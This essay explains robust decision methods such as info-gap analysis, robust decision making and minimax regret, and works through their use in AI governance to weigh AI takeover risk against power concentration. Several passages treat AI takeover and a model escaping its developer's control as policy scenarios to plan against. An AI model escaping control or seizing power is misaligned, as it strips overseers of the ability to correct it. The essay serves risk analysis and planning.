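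The analysts therefore have to decide how many points of error in a score are comparable to an error of 0.1 in a probability. They can't derive the answer from facts about AI, and a different answer could change the recommendation.

Ben-Haim also measures whether an option could benefit from surprises. An option's *opportuneness* depends on how wrong the estimate would have to be for a much better outcome to become possible. Suppose the government would be delighted with 56. Disperse reaches that value if p is 0.1, an error of only 0.1, while Mix never does as long as its scores are exact. Opportuneness can break ties in robustness. If the government required only 20, Disperse and Mix would both meet the requirement whatever the error in p, and the government could choose Disperse for its greater opportuneness.

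### The 2003 SARS outbreak in Vietnam

When people have no equations to check for errors, *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?* (2015) recommends adaptable choices as a substitute for calculated robustness. Decision-makers should expect more surprises than seems natural and keep enough options open to avoid settling on one too early. They should favour outcomes they can steer and whose consequences they can observe. They should avoid sunk costs, exhausted resources and choices that are hard to change. The paper illustrates this advice with the medical response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Vietnam.

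The disease reached Hanoi in late February 2003, when a private hospital admitted a sick businessman. Hospital staff soon fell ill. Nobody knew the cause or how easily it spread, so doctors had no reliable model for calculating a tolerance for error. The authorities isolated patients, traced their contacts and accepted international help. In late April, the World Health Organization announced that Vietnam was the first country to contain its outbreak.

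Isolation fits the guidelines well. Doctors could begin it before they knew the cause, see within weeks whether new infections were falling, and tighten or relax it as they learned more. Relying entirely on one theory of the cause would have left them with few other options if the theory was wrong. Still, one outbreak that ended well is weak evidence that adaptable choices generally work better, especially since the paper appeared twelve years later, when everyone knew the result.

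A government could apply the same guidelines to AI without estimating p. They are a reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them, and not to give one group powers that others could not later take back. However, the doctors in Hanoi could correct their mistakes as they went, and they all wanted to end new infections. A government might not be able to correct a mistake that led to an AI takeover or a power grab, and its members may disagree about which to prevent first.

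### Is it useful to search around a poor estimate?

The most persistent critic of info-gap analysis is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he argues that the method is neither new nor suitable for severe uncertainty.

The first charge rests on a proof that info-gap analysis is a form of maximin, the rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin can be applied to a game in which the government names a policy and an error it claims the policy can tolerate, and an opponent then picks any p within that error of the estimate. If the policy still meets the minimum, the government's score is the error it claimed. Otherwise its score is zero. With a minimum of 44, the government can claim 0.2 for Disperse and score 0.2. If it claims 0.25, the opponent picks p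 = 0.45, where Disperse is worth only 42, and the government scores zero. A government that follows maximin will therefore pick the most robust policy and claim the largest error that policy can tolerate.

The proof is sound, but the two methods aren't interchangeable. Maximin applied to the original table always picks Mix, whereas info-gap analysis picks Disperse if the government needs 48. Ben-Haim replies that the methods answer different questions. A worst-case analyst asks how bad things could get, which requires a meaningful worst case. An info-gap analyst asks how wrong the model could be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which makes sense even if nobody knows how large the errors might be.

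Sniedovich's second, more serious charge is that the method examines only the region around the best estimate, which is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich proves that an option's robustness doesn't depend on how much uncertainty lies beyond that region. In the main example, Disperse tolerates an error of 0.2 at a minimum of 44 whether the advisers think p could be anything up to 0.5 or anything up to 1.

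In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two securities whose estimated future values are 16 and 14 per unit, and the required return is 10. The most robust portfolio puts 60% in the first security. If both estimates are 20 instead, the most robust portfolio puts half in each security and tolerates almost twice as much error. An investor who can't justify trusting either pair of estimates has no good reason to prefer either portfolio.

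If the two ministers who put p at 0.20 and 0.80 both require a minimum of 48, the first will choose Disperse, which tolerates an error of 0.1, and the second will choose Centralise, which tolerates about 0.17. They will disagree as much as before. If they require only 44, both will choose Mix. The method can therefore settle a dispute over the estimate, but only if the minimum is low enough for a single policy to meet it at both estimates.

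Looking only near the estimate can also produce a strange ranking. Suppose developers will accept shared safety rules only if the rules are much stricter. The resulting policy, *Strict Mix*, scores 63 if alignment is hard and 43 if a power grab is the main danger. Its expected value is 43 + 20p, so it meets a minimum of 44 whenever p is at least 0.05. From the estimate of 0.2, it tolerates an error of 0.15, while Disperse tolerates 0.2. Disperse therefore ranks higher under info-gap analysis, even though it falls below the minimum for every p above 0.4 and Strict Mix does so only for p below 0.05.

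Ben-Haim considers Sniedovich's criticism, which includes the phrase "voodoo decision making", tendentious. He argues that every method for finding robust decisions starts from the analyst's models, and that large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range, while small robustness justifies it only near the estimate. Analysts, he says, have to judge for themselves whether the robustness is large enough. This is a good defence of choosing Mix when the minimum is 44, but a poor one of choosing Disperse when it is 48. To judge whether a tolerance of 0.1 is large, an analyst needs some idea of how large the errors could be, and the method was supposed to work without that.

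The dispute later spread to ecology, where researchers had used the method to plan conservation. According to the Info-Gap Center, a website that sides with Sniedovich, Burgman and Regan argued in a 2014 letter that info-gap analysis fills a gap in ecologists' methods. Sniedovich (2014) replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* that there was no gap, because mathematicians had used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since about 1960.

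This is easy to remedy, at least for a probability, because p must lie between 0 and 1 and the government can check each policy over the whole interval. If it requires 44, Strict Mix is acceptable over 95% of the interval and Disperse over 40%. But comparing policies by these percentages treats equal lengths of the interval as equally important, which comes close to assigning probabilities.

### Good enough across many futures

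Info-gap analysis is one version of a more general rule called robust satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for seeking an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. Robust satisficing means picking the option that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule as researchers apply it to policies tested by computer simulation. They leave info-gap analysis aside, but their arguments about satisficing and probability are still relevant to it.

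The case for robustness starts from the fact that a policy that is best under someone's favourite probability may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad think the rules for sets of probabilities have a related fault. E-admissibility permits a policy if it is best under at least one probability in the set, and worst-case expected value judges each policy only by the probability under which it does worst. Intuitively, the other probabilities in the set should count as well.

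Suppose, as before, that the advisers think p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the government requires 44. Mix is good enough over the whole range, while Centralise is good enough only over the top third and Disperse only over the bottom quarter, so a robust satisficer picks Mix. If the government requires 46, Mix is never good enough. Centralise is good enough over a quarter of the range and Disperse over an eighth, so the robust satisficer picks Centralise instead.

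Mogensen and Thorstad worry that these fractions tacitly reintroduce the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. To say that one policy is acceptable over more of the range than another, an analyst needs a way to measure parts of the range. If that measure expresses how likely each value of p is, the analyst can average the values. Treating them all as equally likely gives p = 0.5, and the government could then maximise expected value. Savage had raised the same objection to putting probabilities on probabilities.

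One possible reply is that a measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. If the evidence supports no single number, as Levi thinks can happen, then no value in the range is correct, and the analyst can measure the range without saying which value is likely to be true. But researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct value exists. The reply is also much weaker when analysts count the futures in which a policy succeeds, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

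Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy with voting to explain why a decision-maker should look for policies that are good enough across the range instead of policies that are best across most of it. They compare the probabilities in the set to voters. Counting where each policy is best resembles an ordinary election, in which each person votes for one candidate, while counting where it is good enough resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% in an ordinary election and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve the other too, so the split would not hurt the combined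 policy. Vote splitting matters for policy because analysts can always divide one option into several slightly different ones.

The protection works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed when the list of options changes. Analysts who simulate policies usually define "good enough" by regret, which depends on the best available option and so can change with the list. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute minimum, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it. In the hopeless state discussed earlier, every policy has tiny regret, so a regret standard would count them all as satisfactory.

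With an absolute minimum, robustness can fail to favor an option over one it dominates. An improved Mix that scores 50 in both states is better than the original, which scores 45, but both meet a minimum of 44 at every p. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and discarding dominated options separately.

They conclude only that the rule deserves further study. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods might be better still and need no standard of "good enough". There is also little evidence from experience, since nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

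### Who sets the minimum?

Sometimes the minimum comes from outside the analysis. Ben-Haim gives the example of a regulator who requires the chance of failure to be below one in a million per year. No such standard exists for AI takeovers or power grabs. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put each risk at roughly one in ten even with practical safeguards, so a government that adopted a one-in-a-million standard would probably have to reject every option.

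A minimum for the overall expected value also allows a lower risk of extinction to make up for a higher risk of tyranny, or the reverse. Officials who reject that trade-off could set a separate minimum for each state. If they set both at 50, only Centralise passes when alignment is hard and only Disperse passes when a power grab is the main danger, so no option passes in both states. Mix is the only option that scores at least 45 in both. The ministers would not need to agree on p to use separate minimums, but they could have the same disagreement over where to set them.

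The people who set the minimum may also have an interest in the result. Officials who expect to run a centralised project could call for a high minimum against misalignment and a low one against power grabs. With a single minimum and a best estimate of 0.2, a supporter of Disperse could get the result they want just by raising the minimum from 45 to 46. A legislature could make this harder by debating the minimum before analysts calculate any tolerances, and by asking for results across a wide range of minimums.

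Any fixed minimum also ignores how badly an option fails. If the government requires 48 and alignment is hard, Disperse scores 20 and Mix would have scored 45, but the method counts both as failures. Officials who think a score of 20 means losing control to AI and 45 is merely disappointing have a good reason to lower the minimum to 45, but they would then be choosing the minimum because it leads to Mix.

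## How does robust decision making test policies across many simulated futures?

If no available policy meets a government's minimum, the government can lower the minimum or look for a better policy. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for finding one. Analysts test each proposal in many simulated futures, identify the conditions shared by the futures where it fails, and revise the proposal accordingly.

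Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed RDM from the 1990s onwards. One of them, Lempert, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. People have to agree on the odds before such analysis can rank their options. With RDM, the two ministers who disagree about p, the probability that alignment is hard, would first see how each policy performs at every value of p, then ask which values are worth arguing about.

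### Setting up the test

An RDM study begins by listing four things: the uncertainties that the government can't control, the policy levers it can change, the relations between them (usually expressed as a computer simulation), and the measures of success. The people affected help write these lists so that the test includes the futures each side fears.

In the main example, the uncertainty is p, the levers are the three policies, the relation is the formula for expected value, and the measure of success is the expected value it gives. Suppose each value of p from 0 to 1 is one future and the government requires an expected value of at least 40. Centralise fails when p is below 0.5, Disperse fails when p is above 0.5, and Mix never fails.

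Analysts often measure success by regret instead, which can change the ranking considerably. The table also shows how often each policy comes within 10 points of the best.

| Option | Futures with a score of at least 40 | Futures with a regret of at most 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centralise | 50% | 58% |
| Disperse | 50% | 60% |
| Mix | 100% | 63% |

Mix is far ahead on the first measure but barely ahead on the second, because one of the other policies does much better than Mix when p is close to 0 or 1. Both columns count futures, so one extreme case can't determine the result, as it can with minimax regret. But a count, like any fixed minimum, doesn't measure how badly a policy fails.

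### Describing where a policy fails

Analysts don't need a computer when only one quantity is uncertain. But suppose that an unknown share of developers, e, secretly ignore the shared safety rules. If alignment is hard, Mix's score falls steadily from 45 when everyone complies to 25 when nobody does. Its expected value is then 45 − 20ep, which is below 40 when ep exceeds 0.25. If analysts sample all combinations of e and p from 0 to 1 evenly, Mix now fails in about 40% of futures.

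The government needs more than that percentage to know what to fix. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. One common technique, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one uncertainty, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the failure rate among the futures that remain. It ends with a description such as "e and p are both above 0.4". A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes, but analysts usually have to trade one aim against the other.

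| Description | Share of all failures it captures | Share of its futures that are failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| e and p both above 0.3 | 98% | 81% |
| e and p both above 0.4 | 84% | 94% |
| e and p both above 0.5 | 62% | 100% |

The middle description is probably the most useful here because it identifies evasion as the weakness, and inspectors can look for evasion even if nobody can measure p.

The government could therefore make the policy adaptive. An adaptive policy combines an action to take now, a "signpost" to watch, and a further action to take if the signpost shows trouble. Suppose the government starts with Mix and inspects developers. If more than 40% are breaking the rules, it licenses only a few reliable ones. This scores 57.5 if alignment is hard and 27.5 if a power grab is the main danger, halfway between Mix and Centralise in each case.

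This revision cuts the failures from 40% of futures to 28%. But nearly nine in ten of the remaining failures occur when evasion is common and p is below about 0.42. In those futures, a power grab is the more likely danger, and the licences have left fewer people in control of AI. The overall failure rate doesn't show this pattern, which is a good reason to repeat scenario discovery after every revision.

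If the government issued licences only when p was also above 0.42, failures would drop to about 7% of futures. But a government that could observe p that accurately would have little need for RDM. A trigger's value depends on what officials can find out before they have to act.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In one of the first full RDM studies, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. Standard economics favours the tax. The case for adding a subsidy depends on how much other problems, such as buyers waiting for one another to try a new technology first, slow its spread. Economists had no agreed way to estimate that.

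The study compared four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. The tax was set to rise every year, but never faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and to fall back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy was set to end when the new technology won a large enough share of the market or failed to reach a minimum share in time.

Robalino and Lempert used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow their own rules and influence one another. The decision-makers were producers choosing between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. They had imperfect information and learned from their own experience and from other users. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including future technology costs, producers' attitudes to risk and the damage from climate change.

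The researchers took a plausible range for each input from earlier economic studies. They also required every simulated future to reproduce economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000. They then used a computer to search for the most varied futures that met this requirement, and found 1,611. Although all of these futures matched the same history, their mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

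Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone both consistently performed worse than the other two strategies, a tax alone and a tax combined with subsidies. To compare those two, the researchers calculated regret in terms of the present value of world economic output. The tax alone did better when climate damage was low and few obstacles slowed the spread of technology, and the combination did better otherwise. Choosing the tax alone when the combination was better cost much more than the reverse mistake.

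Robalino and Lempert then reintroduced probabilities. They charted which strategy had the higher expected output for each pair of beliefs about whether climate damage would be high and whether the obstacles to new technology would be serious. Someone who maximised expected value could find their own beliefs on the chart and choose the strategy with the higher expected output there. The combination came out ahead across most of the chart, so people with very different beliefs should support the same policy, much as ministers who put p at 0.40 and 0.55 should both choose Mix.

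The comparison had focused on only a few of the 30 inputs. While writing up the results, the researchers ran another search, this time through the remaining inputs, for a plausible future that would contradict their conclusion, and found none. They did not study how to make a later legislature keep to the triggers. That omission would matter more for AI, because a government that gains emergency control over AI companies might refuse to give it up.

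A later study of the Colorado River Basin built an adaptive policy differently. Analysts found the best package of water projects for each of many futures. The policy started with the projects that appeared in most of those packages and kept the others in reserve. For AI, the best package might include outside audits in nearly every future but centralised development in only some. A government could then begin the audits before deciding whether to centralise development.

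### Proposals for AI governance

A 2023 proposal would apply this method to AI governance using an agent-based model in which AI companies, governments, international bodies and members of the public react to one another. The uncertainties would include how quickly AI capabilities grow, how many laboratories work in secret and how willing the public is to push back. The policy levers would include audits, monitoring of the chip supply, funding for alignment research and licences for developing AGI.

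A search algorithm would combine these levers into policy packages and keep the "Pareto-optimal" ones, meaning no other package did better on one objective without doing worse on another. Analysts would look for futures in which these packages failed, search for packages that did better in those futures, and test the new packages on tens of thousands more futures. The proposal was a sketch, and its writer knew of nobody who had used the method for this purpose.

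Its list of measures covers safety, fairness, public trust and international cooperation, but not the chance that a small group seizes power. A search using that list could favour strict licensing because it reduces the risk of an AI takeover, without counting the power it gives to licence holders and the officials who choose them. Analysts could easily add the missing measure, but they would still have to decide how to trade off the two catastrophes, because Centralise, Disperse and Mix are all Pareto-optimal.

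*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests using RDM for a narrower decision about which emergency capabilities a government should build. A broad set of AI scenarios would call for far more capabilities than any realistic budget could cover. Officials should therefore favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. They should review the choice when conditions reach signposts agreed on in advance.

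AI companies already use such triggers. In their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous capability. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that these triggers work only inside each company and treat each hazard separately. They don't cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables safety measures in biology laboratories, or a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. Companies and governments might have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis.

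Mengesha proposes a registry to which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would submit their plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

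Companies have reasons to resist, since preparation benefits everyone but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity, and vague commitments leave a company more room to bargain with regulators. Triggers can also be set so low that they cause false alarms, or so high that harm builds up unnoticed. Mengesha draws mainly on experience with nuclear safety, pandemics and infrastructure, so such a registry remains untested for AI.

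The registry could expose a conflict between the two AI risks before a crisis. Suppose a defence ministry plans to take over a company whenever one of its models escapes. The plan might help prevent an AI takeover, but it would also give any official hoping to seize power a reason to declare an escape. Other organisations could object in advance if they knew of the plan. But Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict access to some filings, so the public and the legislature might never see the plans that most needed scrutiny.

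In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. When a policy makes sense only if AGI is near, they recommend that governments state that assumption and plan to reconsider the policy. Possible triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress include AI automating more than half of AI research and AI completing weeks-long software projects without help.

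Sarma and colleagues advise against responding automatically when AI reaches a milestone. AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They also warn that badly designed early regulation could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. Their review uses scenarios to organise this advice and doesn't simulate any policies.

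A government could combine the two approaches by committing to a public review within a fixed time rather than to a particular response. This would make a warning harder to ignore without automatically giving anyone new powers. It would work badly if a crisis developed faster than the review, or if companies kept the relevant information secret until it was too late.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an adaptive policy is robust instead of simulating it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Koh and Sanguanmoo, considers a regulator who limits how quickly a firm can develop a dangerous technology and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Within their model, such limits are robust to differences in how the firm learns and what it wants. The proof covers firms that take risks at society's expense,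 but not regulators who abuse the power to set the limit.

### Could models of an AI race supply the futures?

An RDM study needs a simulation that is quick enough to run thousands of times and includes the outcomes people care about. Several recent models of racing and pausing are quick enough, because they consist of a few equations.

The closest to an RDM study is the model by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A laboratory divides its growing supply of computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The chance of catastrophe at any moment is

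λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having such a model in use, and the second is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower development prolongs the first danger, so it helps only if the laboratory uses the time to learn enough about safety.

Nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan takes most of the starting assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up.

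Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes about 17 months if all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as the best estimate. The regulator has at most 30 months, including the year of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. This 57% threshold is similar to an info-gap tolerance, but it applies to every policy instead of just one.

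Gan also tests rules for slowing AI development against ten versions of how safety research might work. For example, the research might become more productive as AI improves. In each version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed.

| Rule | Worst result across the ten versions | Best result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
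| Pause and move research computing power to safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Cap the monthly danger | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |
| Make researchers use older AI models | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |

Someone who judged the rules by their worst result would choose the pause, although the cap has the best single result. Rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most reliable. Rules that cause delay late in development can backfire, because more time passes while very capable models are in use. RDM is meant to find this kind of weakness. However, ten versions are few, and Gan doesn't use scenario discovery to describe which conditions cause each rule to fail. The only catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so a rule would score the same whether it left many companies or one dictator in charge.

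A rival country can change these results. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and learns partly by copying the leader. If that country keeps racing, the cap and the rule about older models reduce the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the worldwide chance of one. Both rules slow the leader late in development, which lets the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

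The two countries could agree to pause together, but computing power continues to grow during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, an agreement can last until about month 19. If both countries also do verified safety research, it can last until about month 25, and if monitoring costs half as much, until about month 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. These dates could serve as signposts for renegotiation. The model measures each country's share of strategic control, but not who holds it inside the country.

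*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model's inputs are the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the cost of uncontrolled AI and uncertainty about the technology. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on the inputs, both states race, both pause, each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the other tries to overtake it. If the cost of uncontrolled AI is high enough, pausing is the better choice for both.

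The best outcome for a state in this model is a "safe win", in which it gains supremacy without losing control of its AI. But a leader who used that supremacy to become a permanent dictator would also count as a safe winner. For the conflict between takeover and power concentration, this is a more serious problem than leaving power out of the model.

The models also disagree about how danger affects a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a greater shared risk widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting is worth little. An agreement to share the winner's gains can remove that incentive. Verification slows the race at first but makes its final stage less stable. An analyst who built an RDM study on only one of these models could easily recommend warnings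 about catastrophe as a way to stop a race, or dismiss them as useless, depending on the model.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on a much larger scale. For political manipulation alone, it lists 31 possible actions, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search algorithm selects promising combinations, and a language model rewrites short stories about AI harms as if those policies were in force. A model trained to match ordinary people's ratings then estimates how much the harm has fallen. The study explores many policies but only three stories for each type of harm, whereas RDM typically tests a few policies in many futures. The study covers manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, but not takeovers or power grabs.

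There is no known complete RDM study of the conflict between AI takeover and power concentration. An advocate of RDM who proposed a consultancy for such work in 2026 also knew of nobody applying it to AI governance. None of the race models described here scores a power grab within a country separately from an AI takeover. To compare Centralise with Disperse, analysts would need to add to these models at least the number of people who control the most capable systems, the strength of the checks on them, and the chance that they use the systems to seize power.

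### Does an invented model give invented robustness?

The obvious objection is that the equations for an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup would be guesses, since nobody has seen either, and running them thousands of times wouldn't add evidence that they are right.

The same dispute helped to shape RDM. RAND had detailed combat simulations in 1982, when Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British force set out to retake them. While the ships were still at sea, sceptics challenged the model-builders to predict the war. The model-builders declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model to predict. RDM's defenders answer that a model can still help a commander decide which ships to bring. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a similar case for simulating AI regulation, because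 even a simplified model can reveal unintended consequences before they affect anyone.

This reply is stronger when a simulation finds a failure than when it finds none. A model can show that a policy could fail by including just one plausible way for it to go wrong, but it has to include every important way to show that the policy is robust. When p was the only uncertainty, Mix met the minimum of 40 in every future. After evasion was added, the same policy fell below the minimum in 40% of futures.

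The percentages are also less reliable than the descriptions. If analysts decided that at most half of developers would evade the rules, Mix would fail in about 15% of futures instead of 40%, but the condition for failure would still be that e times p exceeds 0.25. A government could use that condition to plan inspections even if it rejected both percentages. But the condition depends on how much evasion is assumed to lower Mix's score. If complete evasion lowered it by 5 points or less, Mix would never fail, so officials should ask for evidence of the mechanism before they pay for a remedy.

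Evidence of this kind is scarcer for AI than it was for carbon taxes. Robalino and Lempert could reject any simulated future that didn't match 50 years of economic history, but there is no comparable record for testing AI models. Sarma and colleagues found that even the influential models for forecasting AGI come from small teams, that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them, and that some of the models' inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Gan describes the numbers in the pacing scenario as judgments, not estimates.

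Analysts can reduce the problem by using several models with different assumptions, and by asking people who oppose a policy to look for its failures. The minister who fears misalignment could search for futures in which Disperse leads to a takeover, and the other minister could search for futures in which Centralise leads to a coup. Each would have to show the other how the failure happens. They might still disagree about how likely it is, but if both accept that it is possible, they have something specific to guard against.

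## When do these methods disagree with expected value?

In the main example, maximin and minimax regret both pick Mix. Maximising expected value also picks Mix if p, the probability that alignment is hard, is between 0.375 and 0.583. A robust rule disagrees most sharply with expected value when it picks an option that isn't best under any probability, like the weak compromise. More often, it picks an option that is best under some probabilities but not others, and an analyst can work out which probabilities those are.

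### Two options

With two options, A and B, minimax regret always agrees with expected value for someone who thinks that the state that most favors A and the state that most favors B are equally likely and that no other state is possible. Suppose a government must choose between them, and A scores up to G points higher than B in some states and up to L points lower in others. The largest regret is G from choosing B and L from choosing A, so minimax regret picks A when G is greater than L. Under the belief above, the expected gain from choosing A over B is ½G − ½L, which is also positive when G is greater than L.

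*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives the same rule in terms of each option's largest advantage over the other. When the two options' scores can vary separately, a formula in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reduces to picking the option whose range has the higher midpoint. Centralise ranges from 10 to 70 and Disperse from 20 to 60, so both midpoints are 40, which is why minimax regret couldn't separate them.

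A more realistic case uses the break-even rule, under which a measure's net effect is m − wc, where m is the cut in takeover risk, c is the added risk of a power grab, and w is how bad a power grab is relative to a takeover. Suppose experts agree only that m is between 2 and 10 percentage points, c is between 3 and 12 percentage points, and w is between 0.1 and 1.5. The net effect is then 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.7 at best and 2 − 1.5 × 12 = −16 at worst. The maximum regret is 16 for adopting the measure and 9.7 for rejecting it, so the minimax-regret choice is to reject it.

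Someone who spread their beliefs evenly over the three ranges would be indifferent between adopting the measure and not, since the averages are 6 for m, 7.5 for c and 0.8 for w, and 6 − 0.8 × 7.5 = 0. Minimax regret is less favourable to the measure because the harm is the product of two uncertain numbers, so its highest value, 18, is much further from the average of 6 than its lowest, 0.3. If the same person thought w was probably low, with an average of 0.5, they would expect a benefit of 2.25 points and adopt the measure. Someone using minimax regret would still reject it, because the rule depends only on the ends of the ranges. They would adopt it if the upper limit of w were below 0.975. Officials who used the rule to avoid arguing about the likely value of w would therefore have to settle the highest value worth considering.

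The answer also depends on which extremes can occur together. Perhaps a strict version of the measure has large effects on both risks and a mild version has small effects on both, so that c rises steadily from 3 to 12 as m rises from 2 to 10. The worst combination, a small m with a large c, is then impossible. The net effect ranges from −8 to 8.8, so adopting the measure minimizes the maximum regret.

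A less obvious problem is that the results depend on the unit of harm. These figures count harm in takeovers, but an analyst could equally count it in power grabs by dividing everything by w. With the original ranges, the net effect would then run from −10.7 to 97, and minimax regret would adopt the measure it rejected when harm was counted in takeovers. Expected value would also change, with the average for the person with evenly spread beliefs rising from 0 to about 4, but the change is much larger for a rule that uses only the extremes.

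Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for a wrong decision. On that reading, the government might have to pay up to 16 if it adopts the measure and up to 9.7 if it rejects it. Opocher accepts that the payment may be impossible in reality, as it would be after a takeover. Opocher also reports a common complaint that the case that determines a minimax result is often implausible. Here, that case combines the smallest benefit, the largest side effect and the harshest view of power grabs.

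### Dividing the choice

Governments can sometimes combine two options by splitting a budget or applying a rule to only some developers. They could also choose between the options by lottery, which has the same mathematics. Manski's formula gives option A a share of G/(G + L), where G is the most A could gain relative to B and L is the most it could lose. If the measure's effects scale with its coverage, minimax regret would apply it to 9.7/25.7 of developers, or about 38%, and the largest regret would fall from 9.7 to about 6.

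Manski defends this kind of diversification as a balance between two errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. Committing fully to one option rules out one error but leaves the other at full size. Someone who maximises expected value would adopt the measure everywhere or nowhere, unless both had the same expected value. This contrast depends partly on the assumption that effects grow in proportion to adoption. The first inspectors a government hires will probably find the easiest problems, and when returns diminish like this, maximising expected value also means spreading the money.

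In the main example, minimax regret adds some Centralise to Mix because this lowers the largest regret. Let x be the share given to Mix. The regret is 25x if alignment is hard and 15x + 50(1 − x) if a power grab is the main danger. Both equal 20.8 when x is five-sixths, compared with a largest regret of 25 for Mix alone.

No other mixture does better, and the proof uses probabilities. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) treats minimax regret as a game against an adversary called Nature. In the main example, Nature would choose p, the probability that alignment is hard, to maximize the government's expected regret. A government that knew whether alignment was hard would score 70 if it was and 60 if it wasn't, for an average of 60 + 10p. A government that doesn't know can do no better on average than the policy with the highest expected value.

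| p | Average score if the state is known | Best expected value if it isn't | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.375 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.583 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.80 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 10.0 |

The lowest expected regret the government can achieve is largest at p = 0.583, where it is 20.8. No policy or mixture can therefore have a regret below 20.8 in both states. A mixture of five-sixths Mix and one-sixth Centralise has a regret of 20.8 in each state, so it gives the government the lowest possible maximum regret.

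An expected-value maximiser who put p at 0.583 would therefore find this mixture optimal, but no better than Mix or Centralise alone, because the two tie at that probability. That belief doesn't determine the exact shares, which come from the need to protect against both states.

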